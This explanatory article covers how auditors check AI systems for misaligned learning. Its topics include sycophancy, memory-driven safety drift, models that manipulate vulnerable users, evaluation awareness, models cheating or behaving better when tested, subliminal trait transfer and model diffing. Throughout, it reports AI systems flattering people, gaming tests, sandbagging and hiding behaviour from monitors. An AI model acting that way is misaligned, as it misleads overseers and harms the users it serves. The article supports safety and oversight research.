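# How to check what an AI system has learned before it becomes dangerous

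## What it means to check what an AI system has learned

Checking what an AI system has learned means examining it for goals, knowledge or skills that its developers did not give it on purpose. A system can pick these up because of how it is trained. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights, first using an enormous quantity of text and then many scored answers, until the network does well at the tasks its developers set. The developers choose the data and the scoring, but they do not choose everything the network learns, and they mostly cannot tell what it has learned by looking at the weights.

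Much of what an AI system learns is useful or harmless. Misaligned learning is learning that gives a system goals, knowledge or skills its developers did not intend and that could lead it to act against their aims. People look for it through an audit, a structured examination of a system or its developer against stated claims or standards. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish auditing from explaining, because outsiders can examine a system that nobody fully understands if they have records, logs and access. Auditors aim for assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that the system has a stated property.

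### Four ways a system learns

**Training** changes the weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages. Developers take a network that has already learned from a large amount of text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then run reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely.

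OpenAI wrote this account because the process had gone wrong. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The changes included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited this behavior. The model did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy (telling people what they would like to hear), so it released the update. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

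**Reading within a conversation** lets the text in front of the model, called its context, shape its next answer without changing its weights. What the model learns this way is lost when the conversation ends. But a system can learn a good deal about a person from forty lines of chat, and it does this with each new person, after the developer has finished testing.

**Writing to a memory store** makes such lessons last. Software around the model saves notes and later puts the relevant ones back into the context. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured how much this alone can improve an agent (a model that takes actions through software tools). The agent attempted each of 97 simulated bank-service tasks four times. After an attempt, it could write a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" into a store, which it could search the next time. When it was told only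 whether each attempt was right or wrong, its success rate reached 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory. When it also saw the correct solution after each failure, the figure was 2.6 times. The three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and the agent repeated the same tasks, so a real bank should probably expect smaller gains. Still, the agent improved without any change to its weights. A different model that read the finished store also improved, so a lesson can pass between systems that an auditor has only examined separately.

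Memory can also weaken safety training. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work through programming problems for three rounds and save notes on strategies drawn from its own attempts. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with its notes in the context, even though no attacker had altered them. The same researchers describe a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings, so it starts offering refunds nobody asked for. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) explains that such an agent saves interactions that earned good feedback, retrieves those that resemble the current case, and ends up applying widely what worked under particular conditions.

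Memory files are useful to an auditor because people can open and read them. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, notes that an operator can also correct or delete an entry without retraining the model. By contrast, *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) says a central limitation of weights is that their contents are difficult to update and govern selectively.

**Later retraining** changes the weights after release. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes current language models as largely static, because learning new tasks tends to damage old skills. It warns that a model that kept learning could drift from safe to unsafe behaviour because of poisoned data or accidental loss of its safety training. Shao and colleagues observed such a drift in small models. They trained the models for 200 steps on coding problems that the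 models generated and solved themselves, and tested safety every ten steps. The share of safe responses trended downwards.

Retraining also causes an administrative problem. A released model accumulates test reports, reviews by people who tried to break it, and perhaps an outside sign-off. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) observes that each of these refers to one specific set of weights, so they don't cover the retrained model.

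### What there is to find

An auditor may be looking for information a system has acquired, information it uses, goals it pursues or capabilities it has. People often confuse these, so a single example is useful.

Suppose a school licenses a tutoring assistant. A pupil called Ana types half an answer, abandons it, and asks twice whether she is stupid. The assistant infers that she is anxious. Its developer trained it partly on how long pupils stay logged in, and it learned from this that flattery keeps anxious pupils online.

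The inference about Ana is *information acquired*. It is part of the assistant's user model, meaning whatever a system has inferred or stored about the person it is dealing with. A human tutor would notice the same thing, and nobody would mind. The inference becomes dangerous when the system keeps it after it has served its purpose, for example as a lasting record of a child's state of mind that the school never requested and that any later version of the product can access. An auditor checks for it by reading the memory files and looking for signs of the inference in the network's internal computation.

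*Information used* is a narrower category, because a system can register a fact and never act on it. To test for use, the auditor has to change the system's estimate of Ana's anxiety, hold everything else fixed, and compare the decisions. A higher estimate might lead the system to give Ana a gentler first problem, which is good teaching, or to tell her that a wrong answer is brilliant, which harms her.

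A *goal* is an outcome the system steers towards across many situations. Two assistants might praise Ana in identical words, one to help her learn and the other to prolong the session. Their transcripts would match in ordinary sessions but differ when the two aims conflict, for example when Ana has mastered the topic and should stop. An auditor therefore builds cases like that one and observes which aim the assistant pursues. If the assistant pursues long sessions without disclosing it, that aim is a hidden objective, and asking the assistant about its aims may not reveal it.

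A *capability* is something the system can do, whether or not it ever does it. Recognising anxiety from three lines of text and finding the words that move a nervous child are good skills in a tutor, but they would be equally useful to a manipulator. The auditor checks for a capability by setting the task directly and trying hard to get the system's best performance, an effort researchers call elicitation.

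Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give a practical reason for separating goals from capabilities in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy. If the worry is that users will misuse a dangerous capability, the developer can restrict who gets access to it, but this helps much less when the system itself is the adversary. They define misalignment as a system *knowingly* causing harm against its developer's intent, but they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that training has instilled as a kind of instinct, so the flattering tutor counts as misaligned even if it has no plan or malice.

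Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came fairly close to building Ana's fictional tutor in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users of a therapy chatbot. In one version, only 2% of the users were gullible or over-dependent and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their worst impulses. The model learned to recognise those users from background details and encourage those impulses, while giving everyone else normal advice. Harm to one user in fifty barely changes an average over typical users. The manipulative models from these experiments also often scored little worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training.

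The experiment used simulated people and a small model from 2024, so it shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. Real people do seem to favor sycophantic responses, though. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 participants. Given a choice of response styles, a majority preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because of the quality of its advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants also trusted a sycophantic model more. A developer who trains a model on people's approval should expect it to learn some sycophancy.

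### What an auditor can see, and how a check goes wrong

While the network processes Ana's message, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one message to the next, the activations change with every word. An auditor would look in the activations for an inference that has not yet shown up in anything the tutor has written.

The usual instrument is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from activations. To build one for anxiety, an auditor would collect messages from pupils whose anxiety someone has measured independently, run them through the network and record the activations a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. The auditor then fits a formula such as

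score = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + c₃a₃ + … + b

choosing the coefficients c and the constant b so that anxious pupils get high scores and calm ones low scores. If the formula still separates them on messages it was not fitted to, the activations carry information about anxiety. The same recipe can target a user's age. A working probe leaves open whether the tutor ever acts on what the probe picked up, which is why the intervention on Ana's anxiety estimate is a separate check.

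Probing requires white-box access, meaning that the auditor can see the model's weights and activations as well as its inputs and outputs. An auditor with black-box access sees only the inputs and outputs, but can still run useful experiments. For example, a parent could test how an AI tutor responds to nervousness by logging in as two invented pupils who differ only in how nervous they sound.

All of these checks make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless system that the check wrongly flags as having the property, and a miss is a system that has the property and passes. When the property is rare, false positives can outnumber correct flags by more than most people expect. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 systems have a hidden objective, and an audit catches nine of them but also wrongly flags one in ten of the harmless systems. That makes 99 false positives, so only one in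 twelve flagged systems has a hidden objective. The audit also misses one system with a hidden objective, and its results don't distinguish that system from the 891 harmless ones that passed.

Developers can accidentally cause a monitor to miss bad behaviour. Shah and colleagues caution against using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal, because the system may learn to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it.

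### Tripwires, and the order of the checks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this aim in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he proposed tripwires, which are tests that halt an AI project when the system shows signs of dangerous learning. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises the idea as testing a system without its knowledge and shutting it down if it crosses a boundary. A chapter summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists three types. Behavioural tripwires detect attempts to break out of containment, such as an unexpected radio signal. Ability tripwires are regular tests that trigger on a new skill or on suspiciously fast improvement in an old one. Content tripwires monitor the system's internal processing for changes such as a shift in how it represents its final values. Content tripwires require white-box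 access and a way to interpret that processing, and probes are a crude start on them.

Bostrom warned that an advanced system might subvert a tripwire in a way nobody anticipated, and that developers might lose patience with tripwires that kept stopping their work. OpenAI's experience in April 2025 looks like a mild case of the second problem, because the company went ahead on the strength of good numbers despite the warning in its testers' unease. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) raises a similar doubt about relying on people to order a shutdown. They have to judge the system well and then act on that judgment, and they may prefer to keep enjoying its benefits.

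Carnegie Endowment (2024) has since used "tripwire" more narrowly, to mean a capability threshold in an if-then commitment, which is a developer's promise to take set precautions once a model can do some dangerous thing. The paper suggests pairing tripwires with the hardest relevant tests anyone could run, such as having a model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. This is a more exacting form of Bostrom's ability tripwire, and it does not test what the system is aiming at.

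An auditor with full access would start with the system's training, because the data and reward signals suggest what to look for. If a tutor was rewarded for minutes spent online, for example, the auditor would check closely for flattery. The auditor would then examine the activations and memory files to see what the system has inferred about Ana, and use interventions to test whether that inference changes its decisions. The next step is to search for hidden objectives. Researchers practise this in auditing games, where one team plants a property in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. The auditor would also test capabilities, with enough elicitation that a poor score is good evidence of inability. The auditor would use the results to build an assurance case, a reasoned argument from the evidence to a specific claim about a specific version of the system. Choosing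 who should do all this is awkward because the people who know the system best usually work for the company that wants to release it.

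## Why a system that models people is harder to audit

Most audits end with a person reading the transcripts or looking over the design and deciding whether it is acceptable. Even an automated test depends on the judgment of whoever set its pass mark. In 2019 Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant pointed out that a system which has learned how people judge things can produce work that suits the judge, so the judge's approval becomes weaker evidence that the work is good.

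### The transit planner

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) imagine a very capable AI system that has to design the public transport of a new city. Its developers aren't certain it is safe, so they run it in a sandbox, a closed test environment, on data about a fake city and then about stranger fake cities. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and metrics. The developers must then decide whether to go ahead with the real city.

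How hard a system is to audit depends on whether it models people. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures that estimate it, such as asking for their approval. Here, "human model" means a model that captures one of these procedures. For example, a network that accurately predicts whether people will say yes to a proposal is a human model.

Suppose the planner has a model of track, gradients and timetables but not of what impresses a planning committee. If the committee likes its design, the most likely reason is that the design is good. If the planner also has an accurate model of the committee, it can search for designs the committee will approve, including bad ones whose faults the committee tends to overlook, such as repair costs fifteen years away. If a convincing bad design is easier to produce than a good one, the developers should expect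 to be fooled. They will tend to overrate the designs because they judge the sandbox results themselves and have no separate measure of what they want.

School exams have the same problem. If a pupil studies only past papers instead of the subject, the mark reflects skill at passing the exam, and it becomes a worse measure of the pupil's knowledge as it rises.

Kumar and Garrabrant claim that human modelling makes an audit less independent, because it raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgment used to audit them. Mutual information is how much learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. Two separate coin tosses have none. A coin toss and an accurate report of it have one bit, because the report settles which of two equally likely outcomes occurred.

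Taken literally, mutual information is an imperfect test of whether a system models people. A planner that knows nothing about committees but designs good railways will produce work that matches the committee's verdicts, because a competent committee approves of good railways. The overlap that makes an audit unreliable is what remains after accounting for quality, which is information about the committee's tastes and blind spots. Garrabrant later said that he did not intend mutual information as the actual test, and that the right concept may still need inventing.

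### What a pass is worth

Some invented numbers show how much the loss of independence can matter. Of 100 transit designs, 30 are good and 70 are bad. The committee passes 90% of the good ones, which is 27 designs. If it also passes 10% of the bad ones, that adds 7, and the chance that a passing design is good is

27 / (27 + 7) ≈ 79%.

Now suppose the system has learned what the committee likes, and 60% of its bad designs pass. That adds 42 instead of 7, and the chance becomes

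27 / (27 + 42) ≈ 39%.

After a pass, the developers now know only slightly more than they did before the audit, when they knew that 30% of designs were good, even though the committee is still careful and the designs are no worse. The developers would probably not notice, because the pass rate has risen from 34% to 69%, which looks like progress to them.

Failing the audit is almost as reliable a sign of a bad design in the altered case as in the original, since 90% of the rejected designs are bad, compared with 95% before. An auditor who suspects that a system has learned to please the audit should therefore still take bad results seriously but discount good ones.

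A planner that understands people will also produce more good designs, which may be the main reason to build one. In this example, it would have to produce good designs 72% of the time, up from 30%, for a pass to be as reliable as it was originally. It is hard to find out whether a real system improves that much, because the developers would be measuring the improvement with the same committee.

### Pressure from inside and outside the system

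Removing the human model would not entirely remove the problem. If the developers spot a flaw in the planner's design, they will reject the design, debug the system and try again. Over several rounds, this favours versions whose flaws the developers don't spot. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. Suppose each bad version has a 10% chance of passing the developers' checks, and their repairs never fix the real fault. The chance that a bad version passes within ten rounds is then about 65%.

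That is a reason to count how many times a team has repeated an audit before reporting a pass. But while a team might try ten rounds of debugging, a system that contains a model of its judges can compare thousands of candidate designs against predicted approval before it shows anybody one. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this in-loop optimisation to produce a much stronger bias towards fooling the audit.

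Training a chatbot on people's ratings, as in the therapy-chatbot experiment, is closer to the in-loop case than to debugging, because every weight update pushes the chatbot further toward seeking approval.

### Can a useful system do without knowledge of people?

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more engineering work on AI systems that do not model people, but they acknowledged the difficulties. It is hard to say what such a system would be for. Even if it could prove theorems or build things atom by atom, somebody would still have to use that ability to make the future better. They would also have to specify each task so completely that the system never needed to guess what they meant. People are bad at writing such specifications, which is one reason researchers turned to learning from human feedback.

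Tasks also contain information about the people who write them and the people they serve. The specification for a transport network reveals something about how its passengers live. Even abstract puzzles hold clues about their designer, especially if the designer chose them as practice for human problems.

Rohin Shah, the first author of the Google DeepMind strategy paper, debated the proposal with Garrabrant in 2021. By then Garrabrant's main reason for it had changed. He thought that overseers with some view of a system's internals might learn to tell thinking about physics from thinking about people. He saw no hope of their telling whether a system was reasoning about people for legitimate purposes or to manipulate them. A ban on all reasoning about people would at least give overseers a boundary they could detect. The same difficulty applies to the probes described earlier. In a tutoring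 assistant, a probe for "thinking about the pupil" would fire constantly and would not separate good teaching from flattery.

Shah objected that the ban would also rule out a valuable safeguard, human supervision of how a system reasons. A system may learn little about people if they check only whether its answers are right. If they also supervise its reasoning, it will learn a lot about how humans think from their feedback, a point Garrabrant had raised himself. Shah guessed, using a figure he admitted making up, that supervising the reasoning of a physics system would multiply the human information in it by ten. For a sales system, which has to understand customers anyway, he thought the addition would be about 1%. A developer who wants a system ignorant of people therefore has to give up a good deal of human oversight, which Shah thought could make AI much safer.

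The underlying disagreement was about how well oversight can work. Shah expected it to be good enough to prevent manipulation, and he thought plans that rely on it were more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as a plan without human models. Garrabrant was pessimistic about every plan he knew of, but he defended the one without human models because its risks were different in kind and few people had looked into it.

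Events have supported Shah's view on feasibility. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to acquire models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Developers chose the text, and today's leading models learn a great deal about people before anyone begins to supervise them. The proposal remains viable mainly for specialised systems. Shah gave AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of advanced scientific work without a model of people. He favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from marketing.

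Auditors of language models should include some measurements that don't depend on any judge whose approval the system could have learned to win. Travel time and reliability, for example, are good measures of a transport network because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the plan. Where only human judgment will do, a partial substitute is to train a system on ratings from hurried or biased judges and then have careful judges assess its work. If they rate the work highly, the system has probably learned something closer to quality than to the first group's mistakes, though this test can't reveal mistakes that both groups make.

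### When the model can tell that it is a test

Human text includes a lot about AI systems and how people test them, so a language model may have learned about audits and the tastes of the people who run them. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested evaluation awareness. AI companies now face Kumar and Garrabrant's problem in this form. If a model acts differently when it thinks it is being tested, its test results may not show how it acts the rest of the time.

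O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes two ways that a model's awareness of being tested can affect results. The model may score below its real ability on a capability test, which is one form of sandbagging. On a test of what it tends to do, it may seem more honest or cooperative than it would be in use.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the easiest way to measure their awareness of being tested is to count how often that reasoning mentions it. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that the rate of such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes OpenAI as saying that the run was part of the training of its o3 model and came before any safety training, so it is hard to attribute the rise to that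 training. OpenAI also found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased in capability tests and games as well as in alignment tests.

Training on material that resembles the tests can raise a model's awareness of being tested much faster. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one set of artificial temptations that was very similar to material in its training. On that set, the rate at which the model voiced this awareness rose from 20% to 80% over the later stages of training.

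Counting remarks misses cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. O'Brien cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so anyone counting only remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling.

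Evaluators with white-box access can look for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't voice. In Anthropic's procedure for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for interpreting the model's internals reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal signs of awareness connect to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, on LessWrong) gives the figures from the system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

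Researchers can also detect silent awareness from outputs alone. They give a model a harmless habit that it shows only when it believes it is in a test, then count how often the habit appears. *measuring non verbalised eval awareness* uses type hints, which are optional notes in computer code about what kind of data a variable holds. In its default reasoning mode, the model mentioned the test whenever it added extra type hints, so there was little silent awareness for the method to detect. However, the researchers stated in the prompts whether the model was in a test, which is an easier case than a test that looks like ordinary work.

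OpenAI's recent models show high rates of awareness too. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses passages from the GPT-6.2 Astra system card that describe more signs of awareness than its predecessor showed. Chinese models went from almost no measured awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

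These percentages come from different tests with different definitions of awareness, so they can't be read as a single trend. The Mythos figures are the best guide to change over time because they compare several models under one scoring scheme.

### Does awareness change what models do?

If a model recognised every test but behaved the same regardless, its test results would still be good evidence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. It is harder to tell how much it influences them, and in which direction. Cheema's main complaint about the Mythos 5.2 card is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of either.

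One way to study how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour is to interfere with that awareness. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experiment that suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, which would fit with awareness having restrained it, although Hobbhahn says that questions about the cause remain. By contrast, Jonnalagadda (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted or deleted sentences about being tested partway through a model's reasoning and found little effect on its subsequent behaviour. They studied open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and the result may not carry over to the most capable systems. Deleting a sentence about being tested may also leave the model's awareness of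 the test intact.

A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat with a shortcut and added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating dropped from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's dropped only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But the result fits the high white-box score, since Fable 5.2 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

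The largest comparison with real use found the opposite. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a safety test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in anonymised records of real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. It also reports that the models voiced awareness of being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

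The model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought it was being tested on resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it took the genuine warnings for a trick. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones.

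In terms of the transit example, awareness can change the pass rate of good systems as well as bad ones, and an auditor who sees only the test results cannot tell which rate has changed. The test was still somewhat useful for ranking models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says models that scored better on it also tended to do better in real use. To learn how often a model will misbehave, and not just which of two models is better, an auditor needs a comparison with real use or at least an experiment like peralice's.

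Making tests more realistic helps, but OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Models can recognise even replays of genuine conversations as tests, because another model has to simulate the responses of the software tools and those responses aren't always consistent. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may be recognising tests more often than researchers can detect, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A low score for test awareness therefore needs as much scrutiny as any other passing result.

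## Tracing what training taught a system

A model that detects a test can behave differently during it, but it cannot change the data it has already learned from or an earlier saved copy of its weights. Evidence about training is therefore useful even when the model does well on behavioural tests. An auditor can get this evidence by examining the training data, comparing the model before and after training, and running small experiments on the training method.

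### Following behaviour back to the data

A data audit starts with provenance, the record of where each dataset came from, who or what wrote it, and what the developer took out. The EU AI Act includes duties to govern data and keep technical documentation, but Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard this paperwork as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry. Datasets from outside vendors can also introduce unchecked labelling mistakes.

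With a record in hand, a developer can filter the data, for example by deleting instructions for making pathogens or chats in which a tutor flatters a pupil. Data attribution goes the other way, from a behaviour back to the examples that caused it. Suppose the tutoring assistant has told Ana that a wrong answer is brilliant, and the auditor wants to know which training examples made that reply likely. Deleting an example, retraining the model and looking at the reply again would settle it, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of examples. The influence function, a tool from statistics, estimates the result without retraining:

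change in L(q) ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here q is the reply to Ana, z is the training example under suspicion and n is the number of training examples. L is the loss, the error score that training reduces, and L(q) is low when the model is likely to give reply q. The gradient ∇L(z) gives, for each weight, how fast the loss on z rises as that weight increases. The Hessian, H, describes how the average loss over the training data curves as any pair of weights changes. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H and dividing by n estimates how the weights would change if z were absent. Multiplying that change by ∇L(q)ᵀ gives the resulting change in the loss on q. If the result is positive, deleting z would make the reply less likely, so z helped to produce it.

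The estimate can be close, as a model with a single weight shows. Suppose the model learns the average of ten numbers, which is 2, and one of the numbers is 5. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for the 5 is 2 − 5 = −3, so the formula predicts that deleting the 5 would lower the learned average by 3/10, or 0.3. The true drop is 0.33, because the other nine numbers average 1.67.

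For a language model, H takes the most computing resources. A model with 7 billion weights, which is small today, has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, and storing them at two bytes each would take nearly 100 million terabytes. Practical versions ignore most interactions between weights, but they still need a gradient for every example they rank, which takes roughly as much computation as another training pass over the data. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss and that one example matters little, so its results can be misleading when thousands of examples act together. It is most useful for making a shortlist of examples, which a developer can test by retraining a small model without them.

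### Facts that no document contains

A developer who deletes every statement of a dangerous fact may leave enough clues for a model to work it out. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this with geography. The researchers gave five cities, including Paris and Lagos, meaningless names, such as City 50337 for Paris. They trained GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements of the distance or direction between one of these renamed cities and a known city at least 2,000 km away. The training data included no sentence like "City 50337 is Paris", so a filter for such sentences would have removed nothing. When asked which city a name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It could also answer questions that required knowing the city, such as what people eat there.

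The model mostly failed at this task when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its context instead of training it on them. It had therefore probably worked out the cities during training, where nobody could watch it reason. The researchers' 2024 view that the ability was too unreliable to matter yet for safety is out of date, because GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, and today's models are far stronger.

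The same ability can help an auditor. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models can infer the behaviour shown in their training examples and describe it when asked. Asking a model about its habits is an easy first check, although a denial is weak evidence that a habit is absent.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Data can also pass on a trait without containing any clue that a person would recognise, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains something other than numbers and separators, train a student model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and ask the student for its favourite animal. Some students say "cat" far more often than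 they did before training.

Nief and colleagues think this happens only under narrow conditions. They trained their students with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing text placed before a conversation. One model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before it was trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested with no system prompt. An auditor who tested without that prompt could easily have missed the trait.

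Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA. They produced it in Pythia-160M, a very small language model, while training all its weights. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common, and counted how many students preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
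|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

So the risk is greatest when a developer trains a model on the output of a closely related model, which is a common way to make a new version. Transfer between unrelated models was usually slight, but there were exceptions. One student model with different starting weights and data order gained 61 points.

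Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random numbers that matched the teacher's only in how often each one appeared. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%. Part of the signal is therefore a slight excess of certain numbers, which a reader would find meaningless. Rewording ordinary text may not remove such signals either, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that traits can survive faithful paraphrasing.

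The student picked up the teacher's preferences even when it wrote the training text itself and the teacher only supplied probabilities for each next word. An auditor would learn nothing about the teacher from reading that text. These experiments mostly tested small models and favourite animals, so they provide little evidence about how easily a serious hidden objective would spread. But provenance records should at least name the model that generated or scored each dataset, so that an auditor can examine that model too.

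### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts the original experiment, in which researchers trained a model on code with security holes and it then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. A filter that checked only the code would have treated the two datasets alike.

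*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B, a mid-sized open model, on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that spreading a fixed quantity of bad data over more subjects increased the broad misalignment. Spreading the data this way would also make it harder to detect for an auditor who checks a sample from each subject, because each sample would contain fewer bad examples.

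These percentages depend heavily on how the answers are graded. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points to evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when different judges or thresholds score the same answers, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one and reports the model's capability and refusals alongside its misalignment. An auditor should ask for the same comparison before concluding that the data caused the misalignment.

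### Subtracting the old model from the new one

Since data can look harmless and still do damage, it makes sense to examine what the data did to the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this by subtraction. The researchers run 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through the model from before training and the model from after it. They record the activations h at a middle layer for the first five tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position they calculate

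δ = h(after) − h(before)

and average δ over all the passages. The text has nothing to do with the training, so the average picks out a constant bias that the training has left behind. The researchers then translate δ into the words it favours. They also add a multiple of it to the activations while the trained model writes, which exaggerates whatever the training did.

One of the researchers' test models had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The favoured words included "cat" and "kitty", and when the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers. Comparing models exposed a preference that nobody could have found by reading the data.

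The researchers tried the method on 33 models with planted facts, preferences or bad habits. An AI agent given the method's results identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and did over 30 times better on the details. But most of the signal disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data, and commercial training data is usually very mixed.

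*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the models' logits, the raw scores a model assigns to every possible next token. The method counts which tokens appear most often among those whose scores rose the most. It beat activation subtraction at every mixture the researchers tried, including one with twice as much ordinary text as special training text, and it doesn't need access to the activations. But on a model with many planted biases, a single pass found words related to only about a third of them.

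A comparison can also find real changes and miss the important one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tried two methods on a model with a planted assumption that its user was female. Both detected that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, but neither found the assumption, although both had found harmful advice in another model. This is only one planted trait, but it suggests that a general comparison may not reveal what a system assumes about people.

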